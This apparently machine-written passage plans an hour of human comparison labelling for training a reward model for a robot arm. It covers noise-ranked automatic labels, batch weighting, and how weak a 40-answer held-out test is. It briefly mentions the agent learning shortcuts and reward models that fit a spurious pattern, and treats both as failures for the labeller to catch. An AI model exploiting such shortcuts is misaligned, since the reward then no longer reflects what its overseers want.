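Before the person sits down, a program clones the demonstrations and runs the clone in a simulator, 20 times at each of five noise levels. It trains a reward model on the noise-ranked labels and prepares the questions. If the person instead had to wait 45 seconds for each question, the hour would cover only 60 answers. The time could go as follows:

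1. **Five minutes:** watch two runs from each noise level and check that more noise really makes them worse.
2. **Twenty-five minutes, 100 answers:** compare competent deliveries that differ in speed, smoothness or distance from people. If the demonstrator always bumps the shelf, include some deliveries that don't.
3. **Twenty minutes, 80 answers:** after the agent has trained, perhaps the next day, compare its new behaviour with the demonstrations and reject any shortcuts.
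4. **Ten minutes, 40 answers:** after another round of training, judge new clips of the agent and keep these answers out of the training data as a test.

The program also has to keep the automatic labels from outweighing the person's answers. With 40,000 automatic labels, the person's first 100 answers make up only about 0.25% of the data. Drawing half of every training batch from the person's answers would correct this, but the model could then overfit to a few mistaken answers.

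The final test can detect only large failures. If the reward model predicts 34 of the 40 answers correctly, its true accuracy could easily be between the low seventies and the mid-nineties in percent. The person should also watch the arm complete the task several times, because Tien and colleagues' reward models would have passed a test on older clips.

If the check in the first five minutes fails, the noise-ranked labels are unreliable and the program should discard them. The person could then describe the task with a short list of features and use the rest of the hour to answer DemPref-style questions. DemPref needed about half an hour per user for a simple reaching task.
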